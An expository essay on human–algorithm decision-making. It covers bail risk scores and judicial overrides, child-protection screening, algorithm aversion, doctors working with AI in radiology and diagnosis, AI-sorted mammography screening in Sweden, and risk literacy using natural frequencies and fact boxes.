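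A judge who is lenient towards a high-risk 19-year-old may know that the defendant is likely to reoffend and still think he deserves less punishment than a man of 40. If we count only reoffending, this leniency looks like a forecasting error. A legislature that disagrees with the judge can change the sentencing rules, but it can't use a risk score to show that the judge was mistaken.

### Recommendations and blame

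A score can also change a judge's decision without changing her forecast. Kentucky provides a rare example. Judges there could already see each defendant's risk level. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to require money bail from defendants with low or moderate risk, but did not change how risk was calculated.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared these low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk defendants, who received no such recommendation. Decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50% for the low- and moderate-risk group. Part of that rise occurred because the policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which she estimates they had previously used in only about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, she attributes a rise of 30–40% to the recommendation itself for defendants just below the high-risk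 cut-off.

The recommendation also affected decisions when the risk level can have given judges very little information. Among people charged with misdemeanours who had no recorded risk factors, decisions without money bail became about 15 percentage points more common. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges, because whoever designed the policy now shares the blame if a defendant commits a crime after release. Her results fit this explanation, but they would also fit judges treating the recommendation as an instruction from the state.

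Blame could affect a judge's decisions by changing the risk above which she detains someone. This threshold is D/(R + D), where R is the harm of a bad release and D is the harm of a needless detention. If R is 4 and D is 1, the threshold is 20%. If a recommendation to release halves the harm she expects to be blamed for, R falls to 2 and the threshold rises to 33%. She will then release more people, even though her estimate of each person's risk is the same.

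A recommendation to detain can have the opposite effect. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a judge who expects extra blame, B, if she releases someone against advice and he gets into trouble. Her threshold becomes

D / (R + B + D).

If B is also 4, the threshold falls from 20% to 11%. Suppose the algorithm recommends jail, but the judge has learned that the defendant has a place in a treatment programme and puts his risk at 15%. She would release him if she could ignore the advice, but at the lower threshold she jails him despite what she learned. She doesn't believe the algorithm is right, so this is not automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite other evidence against it.

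McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that an algorithm should sometimes give no recommendation, especially when its prediction leaves the right decision most uncertain. The judge can then act on what she knows without having to overrule a recommendation. The court loses some information from the algorithm in those cases, so the policy is worthwhile only if the judge's private information makes up for the loss.

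### Trials of the Public Safety Assessment

Researchers can measure a score's effect more directly by randomly choosing the cases in which judges see it. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first real-world trial of this kind with an algorithmic risk score used the nine-factor Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge either demands cash bail or releases the defendant on a signature bond.

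Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. They counted two kinds of error. The first is demanding bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, and the second is not demanding it from someone who then got into trouble. The first kind can't be observed in any single case, but random assignment lets us compare the totals. Suppose that in 1,000 cases, judges who see the score release 600 people without bail who then behave well, and that in another 1,000 cases, judges who don't see it release 592. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well without bail, so the judges with the score must have made about 8 fewer needless demands for it.

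In the Dane County trial, the score made no significant difference to either kind of error. The PSA alone would have imposed unnecessary bail more often than the judges did, and its overall error rate was significantly higher than theirs when the outcome was violent crime. Llama 3, a language model that newer models have since overtaken, was also harsher than the judges when given the same facts about each defendant.

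This result does not necessarily contradict Angelova's findings, because the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the PSA's own cut-off, which called for bail in 36% of cases, while judges without the score demanded it in 25%. If 5 in every 100 defendants would commit a violent crime, at least 20 of the judges' 25 demands for bail are needless, as are at least 31 of the PSA's 36. A rule that never demanded bail would make only 5 errors, fewer than either. The PSA could therefore rank defendants better than the judges do and still make more errors in this comparison because its cut-off is too strict.

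Whether the judges or the PSA did better also depends on how bad each error is. For violent crime, the judges were clearly better if a needless demand for bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as missing a violent offender. A judge who thinks missing a violent offender is four times as bad as a needless demand for bail uses a ratio of 0.25, and at that ratio the data don't clearly show which did better. The PSA was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried.

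*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger trial in four Utah counties, where judges made the first decision from paper files without a hearing. The table compares it with Dane County, using figures calculated from the counts in the two papers. "Refused" means the judge did not release the defendant without bail.

| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| First arrests | 1,891 | 9,855 |
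| PSA advised against release without bail | 36% | 35% |
| Judges without the PSA refused | 25% | 82% |
| Judges with the PSA refused | 26% | 76% |
| Judges without the PSA agreed with it | 70% | 42% |
| Judges with the PSA agreed with it | 76% | 48% |

The tool recommended against release about equally often in Wisconsin and Utah, but it was harsher than the judges in Wisconsin and far more lenient than those in Utah. In both places, showing judges the score raised their agreement with the tool by only about six percentage points. This fits Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Because of selective labels, we can't tell from the Utah counts whether the extra releases were wise.

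Imai and colleagues raise a further objection to risk scores. The scores predict what a defendant will do if the judge imposes no bail, but the judge needs to know what bail would change. Two defendants may each have a 30% risk of a new arrest. Bail might prevent the first from offending, while the second would offend either way. For a third, bail could increase the risk. A judge who doesn't impose bail on the second defendant may therefore be right, even though she has overridden an accurate score. A better forecast of his risk wouldn't tell her whether bail would reduce it.

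### Child-protection hotlines

Caseworkers who screen reports of child abuse decide which families to investigate. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, they see the caller's account and a risk score calculated from public records. For a time, a technical fault made the system show wrong scores for some families. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga and her colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the score shown was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

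The staff didn't know which scores were wrong, so they must have relied on other information about the family. This supports keeping people involved, but the errors in this case were miscalculated scores. A caseworker may notice that a low score makes no sense for a family with a long record of earlier reports. She is less likely to notice that a correctly calculated score is misleading because the records are incomplete. The study also compared the staff's decisions with the corrected scores, which doesn't establish whether any children were safer.

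Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills randomly varied whether child-protection workers could see an algorithm's score when deciding which reports to investigate. With the score available, fewer children later went to hospital with injuries. The workers seem to have chosen better among children at all levels of predicted risk, and did not simply investigate those with the highest scores. They may have chosen better because the score covered the family's history, which left them more time to discuss the caller's allegations.

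If that explanation is right, counting how often people follow a score is a poor way to measure its value. A caseworker who reads the score, disagrees with it and looks more closely at the allegation may make a better decision than she would have without the score. The Wisconsin trial found no such benefit for judges, so giving people a score doesn't always improve their decisions.

### Distrust and trust

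Psychologists have found that people sometimes rely too little on algorithms but are often quite willing to use them. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and his colleagues let some participants watch an algorithm make forecasts before choosing whether to bet on it or on a human forecaster. Those who had seen it make mistakes were less willing to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. In later experiments, people accepted an imperfect algorithm more readily if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

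In 2019, Jennifer Logg and her colleagues reported the opposite tendency, which they called algorithm appreciation. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise it. They moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than from a person. The effect was weaker when the alternative to the algorithm was their own judgement. Experienced forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, and their estimates were less accurate as a result.

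Both findings can be true because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail and were mostly comparing it with a stranger, while Dietvorst's had seen its mistakes and many were comparing it with themselves. A judge is closer to Dietvorst's participants, since she has professional experience and hears about some of the algorithm's mistakes. She hears about defendants who commit crimes after it recommended release, but not about its needless recommendations to detain. She may therefore come to distrust its advice to release more than its advice to detain, whatever its real error rates.

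People could be more willing to accept a score if they can adjust it slightly, but the adjustments do harm if most of them are bad. As with bail, this pattern appears in hiring, where a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, cited by Angelova and colleagues, found that managers who often overrode hiring recommendations ended up with worse employees.

### How to find out which overrides help

An override is most likely to reflect private information when the official can name a fact that the score lacks and that clearly bears on the outcome. One example is the Harris County magistrate who knew that a defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. As the 62 judges showed, how often officials override is little help in identifying those who do it well. Long experience is little help either.

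A court would need many cases to grade a judge by her results. Suppose the algorithm's failure rate is about 16% and a judge's is 2.4 percentage points higher. The court would need about 930 defendants she had released to distinguish that difference from chance at the usual standard of statistical significance. The average judge in Angelova's study released about 510 in nearly three and a half years, so this would take about six years, and by then the score or the judge might have changed.

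Grading the reasons for overrides may be quicker. If judges record why they are overriding a score before they know the outcome, the court can pool all the cases with the same reason. Suppose judges release people with a predicted risk of 30% because each has a place in a treatment programme, and having a place cuts the risk to 15%. A hundred such cases would probably be enough to show the difference. The court could then include treatment places in the score, or tell other judges to look for them. Judges may mention a treatment place only when they already like a defendant's chances, so the court should also check the outcomes of other defendants who had places.

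This works for lenient overrides, because the court sees what released defendants do. To check harsh ones, the court has to look at similar people whom more lenient judges released, or show a reason to a randomly chosen group of judges and not to the others. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback about released defendants who got into trouble. Feedback on those cases alone could make a judge harsher without making her more accurate. She would also need to hear about defendants with the same score and the same supposed warning signs who came back to court after a colleague released them.

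## Doctors, AI, and doctors working with AI

Researchers who compare doctors with AI can avoid the selective labels problem by using X-rays that specialists have already diagnosed. They can show the same X-rays to a doctor, to an AI, and to a doctor who also sees the AI's answers, and count the mistakes each makes.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, in medicine and other fields, that had tested people alone, AI alone and people working with AI. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. If scores on a test usually vary by about 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

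This comparison is slightly unfair to the combinations. A hospital has to choose between a human and an AI before seeing their results, but Vaccaro and colleagues identified the better one afterwards, so part of its lead may have been luck.

### Why the better party matters

When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.46. When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone, with an average g of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and others, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI alone. They classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, better than either alone.

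Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A hypothetical example shows another possible reason. Suppose a doctor and an AI each judge 100 scans. They are both right on 66, both wrong on 6, and disagree about the other 28. The AI is right in 19 of those disagreements and the doctor in 9, so the AI alone gets 85 scans right and the doctor alone gets 75. The doctor then sees the AI's answers, but switches to them only in the eight disagreements where she feels least sure. If the AI is right in seven of those eight, she now gets 81 right, which is better than she did alone but still worse than the AI.

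The doctor might instead be the better of the two, right in 19 of the 28 disagreements. If she again gives way in the eight where she feels least sure, and the AI is right in only five of them, her score rises from 85 to 87, which is higher than the AI's score or her own without its help. She trusts herself equally often in both examples, but this leads to many more errors when the AI is better. To beat an AI that is right in 19 of the 28 disagreements, she would have to settle at least 20 correctly. Her own opinion is right in only 9, so she would have to give way in at least 11, and in more if the AI was wrong in any of those.

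Nearly all the experiments left the final decision to a person who had seen the AI's answer. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average. Combinations of people and AI lost accuracy when the task was to choose among fixed options, as in most diagnosis, and did better when the task was to create something, such as a text or a picture.

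All the experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so they provide little evidence about recent language models. If the pattern holds, however, as models get better, doctors making the final decision will find it harder to improve on the AI's decision.

### Radiologists who gained nothing from good advice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, examined the mistakes doctors make with advice. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists saw some X-rays alone, some with an AI's probabilities for various conditions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The AI was trained on about 250,000 X-rays but did not use the history. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinions of five experienced chest specialists. That standard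 can be wrong, but other ways of constructing it gave similar results.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined its estimates with a radiologist's own would have been more accurate than 86% of them, so good use of the advice should have helped. The radiologists' estimates did move about 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy did not improve, and they took 4% longer. The clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4%.

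The average conceals two opposite effects. The AI's figures helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when it was uncertain. A perfect reasoner could never lose by receiving more information, so the radiologists must have been combining it badly. Agarwal and colleagues describe how a person uses advice with a formula that, slightly simplified, is

new odds = own odds × (strength of the AI's evidence)ᵇ.

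Odds are the probability that the patient has the condition divided by the probability that he doesn't. The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's figure would be if he had the condition than if he didn't. A doctor who gives the evidence its proper weight has a b of 1. Agarwal and colleagues call a b below 1 automation neglect and a b above 1 automation bias. The radiologists' b was below 1, so they gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its figure as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

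Suppose 20% of patients have a condition. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and puts the probability at 60%, which is odds of 1.5. The AI puts it at 40%, which she takes as further evidence of disease because it is twice the usual rate. The AI's estimate alone would raise the odds from 0.25 to 0.67, a factor of 2.67. If she gives it full weight, she multiplies her own odds by 2.67 and gets 4, or a probability of 80%. If she gives it half weight (b = 0.5), she ends at 71%.

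But the AI's figure already reflects the shadow that worried her. When an X-ray looks this suspicious to her and the patient is ill, the AI usually gives a figure well above 40%. If, among such X-rays, a figure as low as 40% is half as likely for ill patients as for healthy ones, her odds should halve to 0.75, a probability of 43%. If she treats patients whose probability of illness is above 65%, she would not have treated this one without the AI, but she does after seeing its figure, even though the figure should have made her more doubtful.

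Telling the doctor to trust the AI more would make this worse, because if she gave its advice full weight, her estimate would be 80% instead of 71%. The harm comes from counting the same evidence twice. Agarwal and colleagues show that if doctors' only mistake were giving the advice too little weight, it would still improve their decisions, since they would move in the right direction but not far enough.

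Unless doctors can learn to avoid these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues recommend dividing the cases, with the AI deciding some alone and a radiologist deciding others without seeing the AI's figures. In their calculations, most cases are best handled in one of these two ways, and few by a radiologist with AI advice. This resembles McLaughlin and Spiess's proposal that a court's algorithm should sometimes give no recommendation.

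Practice might reduce the mistakes. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's results and finds that most of the studies lacked features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their answers were right. Human–AI combinations performed somewhat better in studies that gave this feedback. Explanations of the AI's answers were associated with gains when people also got feedback and with losses when they didn't. These are comparisons between different studies, so something else may explain the difference. The results fit Kahneman and Klein's point about prompt feedback, if it is extended to intuitions about when a machine is wrong.

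### Language models and written cases

A chest X-ray model answers a fixed list of questions, whereas a language model can discuss a whole case. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran an early randomised trial with 50 doctors and GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in 2023. The doctors worked through written descriptions of difficult cases. All had their usual reference sources, and half also had GPT-4. Raters then scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing who had used the model.

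*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports a trial in which doctors had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 on its own had a median score of 92%. In the older experiments, too, people who consulted a better AI did worse than the AI alone.

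The trial did not measure why the doctors failed to benefit. They may have written poor prompts, held on to their first diagnosis, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. If poor prompts were the problem, better software could solve it. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a later randomised trial built around that possibility, using a custom version of GPT-4 with standing instructions to collaborate with the clinician. But if doctors reject good suggestions, a more capable model may score higher on its own without improving the doctors' scores.

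Both trials used written cases, as did *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, in which 92 doctors worked on five cases with or without GPT-4. The writer of a case has already decided which facts to include. A real patient may leave out an important symptom, and the doctor has to think of asking about it. GPT-4's 92% therefore does not show that it would have diagnosed 92% of patients in a clinic. Much stronger models have since replaced it, but tests of them on written cases have the same limitation.

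Members of the public can also use AI without a doctor. In 2026 Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues published a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, in *Nature Medicine*. They wrote 60 cases and varied the circumstances of each in 16 ways, which gave 960 responses. Three doctors independently judged how urgently each case needed care. According to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a commentary from the American family doctors' association, the chatbot did well on cases of moderate urgency. But it rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were, and 65% of non-urgent cases as more urgent.

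An adviser can only underestimate the urgency of an emergency, because there is no higher category, and can only overestimate that of the least urgent cases. The two figures together therefore mean that the chatbot's advice tended towards the middle levels of urgency. Making it more cautious would catch more emergencies but send even more people with minor complaints to hospital. To improve on both, it would have to distinguish the cases better. The test also used written cases. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, argues that the real test will be triage in practice, where he thinks clinicians still have the advantage.

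### Following wrong advice

Hospitals often keep a doctor in charge to catch the AI's mistakes. That protection can fail if the doctor defers to the AI despite contrary evidence, a tendency called automation bias.

Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 scans, and a doctor working alone would have got seven of the other ten right. If she still corrects those seven after seeing the AI's answers, and wrongly overrules it on two of the 90, the final decisions are right on 95 scans. If the AI's answers sway her so much that she corrects only one of its mistakes, and she still wrongly overrules it on two scans, the total is 89, one fewer than the AI alone.

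This problem doesn't show up in overall accuracy, because a doctor who accepted every answer without looking would still be right on 90 scans. To measure automation bias, researchers have to deliberately give doctors wrong advice and compare their decisions with the ones they make unaided on the same cases. The technical fault in Allegheny County created a similar test, though without the unaided decisions. Staff there followed the wrong scores less often than the correct ones, so people can sometimes recognise bad advice.

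More worryingly, radiologists in Agarwal's experiment who were initially confident that a condition was absent made worse decisions after seeing the AI's figures. This resembles automation bias, although the radiologists in the experiment gave the AI too little weight on average. Counting the same evidence twice can lead a doctor to follow bad advice even when she is sceptical of the adviser, so warning her not to trust the machine too much may fail to correct her mistake.

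### What happens when the AI is switched off

Doctors who work with AI for months may also become worse at working without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied Polish clinics that had introduced an AI to mark possible growths on the screen. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news site, reported in 2025 that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

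If this is a real loss of skill, it could cancel the benefit of an AI that a clinic uses only some of the time. Suppose the AI raises detection from 28% to 34% when it is on, but detection without it drops to 22%. A clinic that uses the AI for half of its patients would still find adenomas in 28% of patients overall.

But the researchers did not assign patients at random, so the patients doctors examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those they examined before. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and other factors. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, still warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall.

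A Norwegian trial shows how much the mix of patients can affect detection rates. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) recorded how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Before and during AI use, they found one in 56% of patients under surveillance after an earlier polyp or cancer, and in 30% of patients with symptoms. If surveillance patients fell from 30% to 10% of a clinic's colonoscopies and patients with symptoms replaced them, the clinic's detection rate would drop by about five percentage points without any change in skill.

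The Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again.

| Colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After the researchers took it away, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start. This is reassuring, but the results are compatible with a lasting fall of about five percentage points in either group. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, and by then they also had about a year and a half more practice, which could have hidden a loss.

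The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the loss would matter less for a clinic that gives up AI permanently than for one that switches it on and off between patients.

### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

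Swedish radiologists have tested an approach that depends less on how one doctor weighs the AI's output. Normally, two radiologists in Sweden read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to a system in which an AI first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

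*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025), by Hernström and colleagues, reported the cancers found at screening in the trial and the radiologists' workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next screening or within two years. The table combines the results from both papers with interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

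| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

In the AI group, radiologists did 44% fewer readings, found 29% more cancers, and called back almost the same number of healthy women. At most about 15% of the women in this group could have had a second reading. This is strong evidence that a screening programme can use AI to save radiologists' time without finding fewer cancers.

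It is less certain that the AI prevented missed cancers. The trial's main aim was to show that interval cancers would be at most 20% more common with AI. They were 12% less common, with a confidence interval from 35% less common to 18% more common. The trial therefore met its aim, but the fall could easily be due to chance, and Lund University's headline about fewer missed cancers overstates the result.

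The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 338/(338 + 82) for the AI group. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of tumours, so most of the remaining 65 were probably cancers that would have come to light after the two years, or never. Finding a cancer early may save lives, but finding one that would never have come to light leads only to needless treatment. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and mostly small, and 23 had not spread into surrounding tissue. Later screening rounds could help to show how many were found early and how many would never have come to light, because those found early should be missing from the AI group's later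 totals.

The trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it doesn't contradict Vaccaro's average. It compared one or two radiologists working with an AI to two radiologists working without one, and in that comparison the AI clearly helped.

### Advice, second reading and sorting

A hospital can also use an AI as an independent reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, in which radiologists read the mammograms without seeing the AI's results. A mammogram with a high enough AI score went to a conference of radiologists even if neither reader found anything wrong. Two radiologists plus the AI did better than two radiologists alone. One radiologist plus the AI did about as well as two radiologists and raised fewer false alarms, according to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site.

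This arrangement prevents the AI from influencing the radiologist's first opinion. If each of them misses 25 of 100 cancers but only 15 are missed by both, at least one of them will notice the other 85. If the radiologist sees the AI's answer first, she may miss some of the cancers that only she would have noticed. Doctors still have to weigh the two opinions, but they do so at the conference, where several doctors discuss a small number of disputed cases instead of one doctor settling every case in a few minutes.

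Reading mammograms also takes up radiologists' time. For every 1,000 women, ordinary Swedish screening took about 2,075 readings and the system in MASAI took about 1,155. Replacing one of two radiologists with an AI would require about 1,000 readings plus the conferences, while adding an AI as a third reader would not reduce the number. A single radiologist advised by an AI would also need to do only 1,000 readings, but she alone would have to judge when to believe it.

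Sorting avoids much of that difficulty, because the AI's score determines how many people look at a mammogram and a radiologist still decides what it shows. We can't tell from MASAI how much of the benefit came from sorting, since the AI also marked suspicious areas, which is a form of advice. Vaccaro and colleagues found that only three of their 106 experiments divided the work in advance, and the average gain in those three, 0.22, was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

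Agarwal and colleagues would go further than MASAI did and let the AI decide some cases alone. In screening, that could mean missing cancers that radiologists now find. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a Norwegian study of past mammograms, reports that the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. If software had cleared every mammogram with a lower score without a radiologist looking at it, about 13 of every 100 of those cancers would have been missed. With a newer version, it would have been six or seven. A programme could miss fewer cancers by automating only the lowest scores, but it would first need to know how many cancers radiologists find among them.

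## Risk literacy, from mammograms to face scanners

In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists who worked with AI called back 1,110 women, and 772 of them (70%) did not have cancer. A woman who is called back wants to know how worried she should be, and her doctor ought to be able to tell her. Both need risk literacy, the ability to understand and use information about risks and uncertain evidence. Gigerenzer argues that people can learn it quickly if they get the numbers in a suitable form.

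### One problem, worked twice

Suppose 1% of women screened have breast cancer. The mammogram is positive for 90% of women with cancer and 9% of women without it. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, divides the probability of having cancer and testing positive by the total probability of testing positive:

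(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.0090 / 0.0981 ≈ 9%.

The alternative is to imagine 1,000 women. Ten have cancer, and nine of those ten test positive. Of the other 990, about 89 also test positive. So about 98 women test positive, and nine of them have cancer, which is again about 9%. Psychologists call these counts natural frequencies.

In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) explain why reasoning from counts is easier than reasoning from percentages by describing an old doctor in a society without writing. She has seen 1,000 people, and ten of them had a certain disease. Eight of the ten showed a symptom, and so did 95 of the healthy people. When a new patient has the symptom, she needs only the 8 and the 95 to put his chance of having the disease at 8 in 103. She doesn't have to think about the base rate, because her counts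 already reflect how rare the disease is. A textbook that says "90% of women with cancer test positive" leaves out the base rate, so the reader has to multiply by it.

*Simple tools for understanding risks* points to another source of confusion. The 90% describes women with cancer and the 9% describes women without it, so the reader has to switch groups partway through the problem. The 9 and the 89, by contrast, both count women from the same 1,000.

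Whole numbers don't help readers interpret a positive test if they leave out how rare the disease is. A leaflet could say that 90 of 100 women with cancer test positive, as do 9 of 100 women without it. A reader who compares the 90 with the 9 will wrongly conclude that about 91% of women who test positive have cancer.

### How much counts help

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 60 students in Salzburg 15 problems of this kind. They accepted an answer only if the number was right and the student's notes showed correct reasoning. Students solved 16% of the problems stated as probabilities and 46% of those stated as counts. Many who answered wrongly multiplied the base rate by the hit rate and stopped there, which in our example gives 0.9%. Some repeated the hit rate, 90%.

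Doctors do no better. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Gigerenzer recalls experiments in which physicians' estimates of the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer ranged from 1% to 90%. He found the same thing in 2007 when he asked 160 gynaecologists to choose between 1%, 10%, 81% and 90%. Only 21% picked the correct answer, 10%, fewer than if they had all guessed. After a training session in turning the probabilities into counts, 87% got it right. Gigerenzer measured this improvement straight after the training, so we don't know how many of the gynaecologists still used counts with patients a year later.

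Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer compared two computer tutorials in 2001 to see how long the effects of such training last. One taught people to turn probabilities into counts, and the other taught them to put probabilities into Bayes' rule. Both groups could apply what they had learned to new problems, but the counts group did better at first and forgot less over the following weeks. This is only mildly encouraging, because the follow-up lasted a few weeks and doctors would need the skill for decades.

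Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs brought together twenty years of research on the question in a 2017 meta-analysis, whose aim they had described in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (2016). On average, 4% of participants solved problems stated in probabilities and 24% solved the same problems stated in counts, as Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) report in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*. The first Salzburg result was therefore unusually good. Unlike most people who read a test result, the students there spent about two hours on 30 tasks and had to write down their reasoning.

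### Why most people still fail

Using counts instead of probabilities raised the share of correct answers sixfold, but three-quarters of people still got the answer wrong. Weber and colleagues looked at what people wrote down and found that many had turned the counts back into probabilities before they started, so they had to use the full version of Bayes' rule and lost the advantage of the counts. Weber and colleagues suspect that school is partly responsible. German pupils spend years calculating with probabilities and meet counts less and less often as they advance, so they may think that a proper mathematical answer has to use percentages.

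Some people also find any arithmetic hard. The Berlin Numeracy Test, which Edward Cokely and his colleagues published in 2012, measures how well people handle numbers with a few short questions. One describes a town of 1,000 people, 500 of whom sing in a choir. Of the singers, 100 are men, and of the other 500 people, 300 are men. Test-takers have to work out how likely a man from the town is to be in the choir, which is 100 out of 400, or 25%. People still get this wrong, although the problem is already in counts and has the same form as the mammogram problem. Among 342 college students who answered problems in both formats, counts helped mainly those who scored high in numeracy. The people who most need help with risks may therefore gain least from a better format.

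Psychologists also disagree about why counts help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage give a partly evolutionary explanation. For most of human history, people learned about risks by meeting cases one after another, so the mind should handle counts more easily than percentages, which are a recent invention. Other researchers think counts help because they reveal nested sets, or groups inside larger groups. The nine women with cancer are part of the 98 who test positive, and the 98 are part of the 1,000. If that is the reason, percentages should work as well once they show the same structure.

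The Salzburg experiment partly tested this. In some versions, students got only the two numbers they needed for the last step. In our example, these would be 0.9% (women who have cancer and test positive) and 9.8% (all women who test positive), or 9 and 98 as counts. Either way, the smaller group is part of the larger one, and a single division gives the answer. Students solved 28% of these problems with percentages, compared with 16% for ordinary probabilities, so the clearer structure probably helped. But it can't be the whole explanation, because they solved 50% with counts, which had the same structure.

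Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999), in *Overcoming Difficulties in Bayesian Reasoning*, told two pairs of critics that nobody still disputed the benefit of counts, only its cause and limits. If the mind processed counts automatically, careful thinkers should have little advantage over careless ones. But Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer, in *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, found that differences in how people process information did predict who reasoned correctly, which suggests that people have to work out the problem's structure deliberately. This is good news for teaching, because a teacher can show the structure in other ways too. Weber and colleagues cite experiments in which tree diagrams and rows of small figures improved people's answers.

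### Fact boxes and what people do with them

A fact box is a small table of counts that compares results for people who had a test or treatment with results for similar people who didn't. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* gives an example of the claims fact boxes are meant to replace. People often hear that mammography screening reduces the risk of dying from breast cancer by 25%. This means that one fewer woman in 1,000 dies of the disease, so deaths must fall from about four in 1,000 to three. A fact box shows both numbers, along with how many women had a false alarm or unnecessary treatment.

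The same paper warns that higher survival rates with screening do not mean that people live longer. A woman who finds a lump at 67 and dies at 70 survives three years after diagnosis. If screening finds the tumour at 62 and she still dies at 70, she counts as a five-year survivor, although she has lived no longer. A fact box avoids this problem by showing deaths among everyone in each group.

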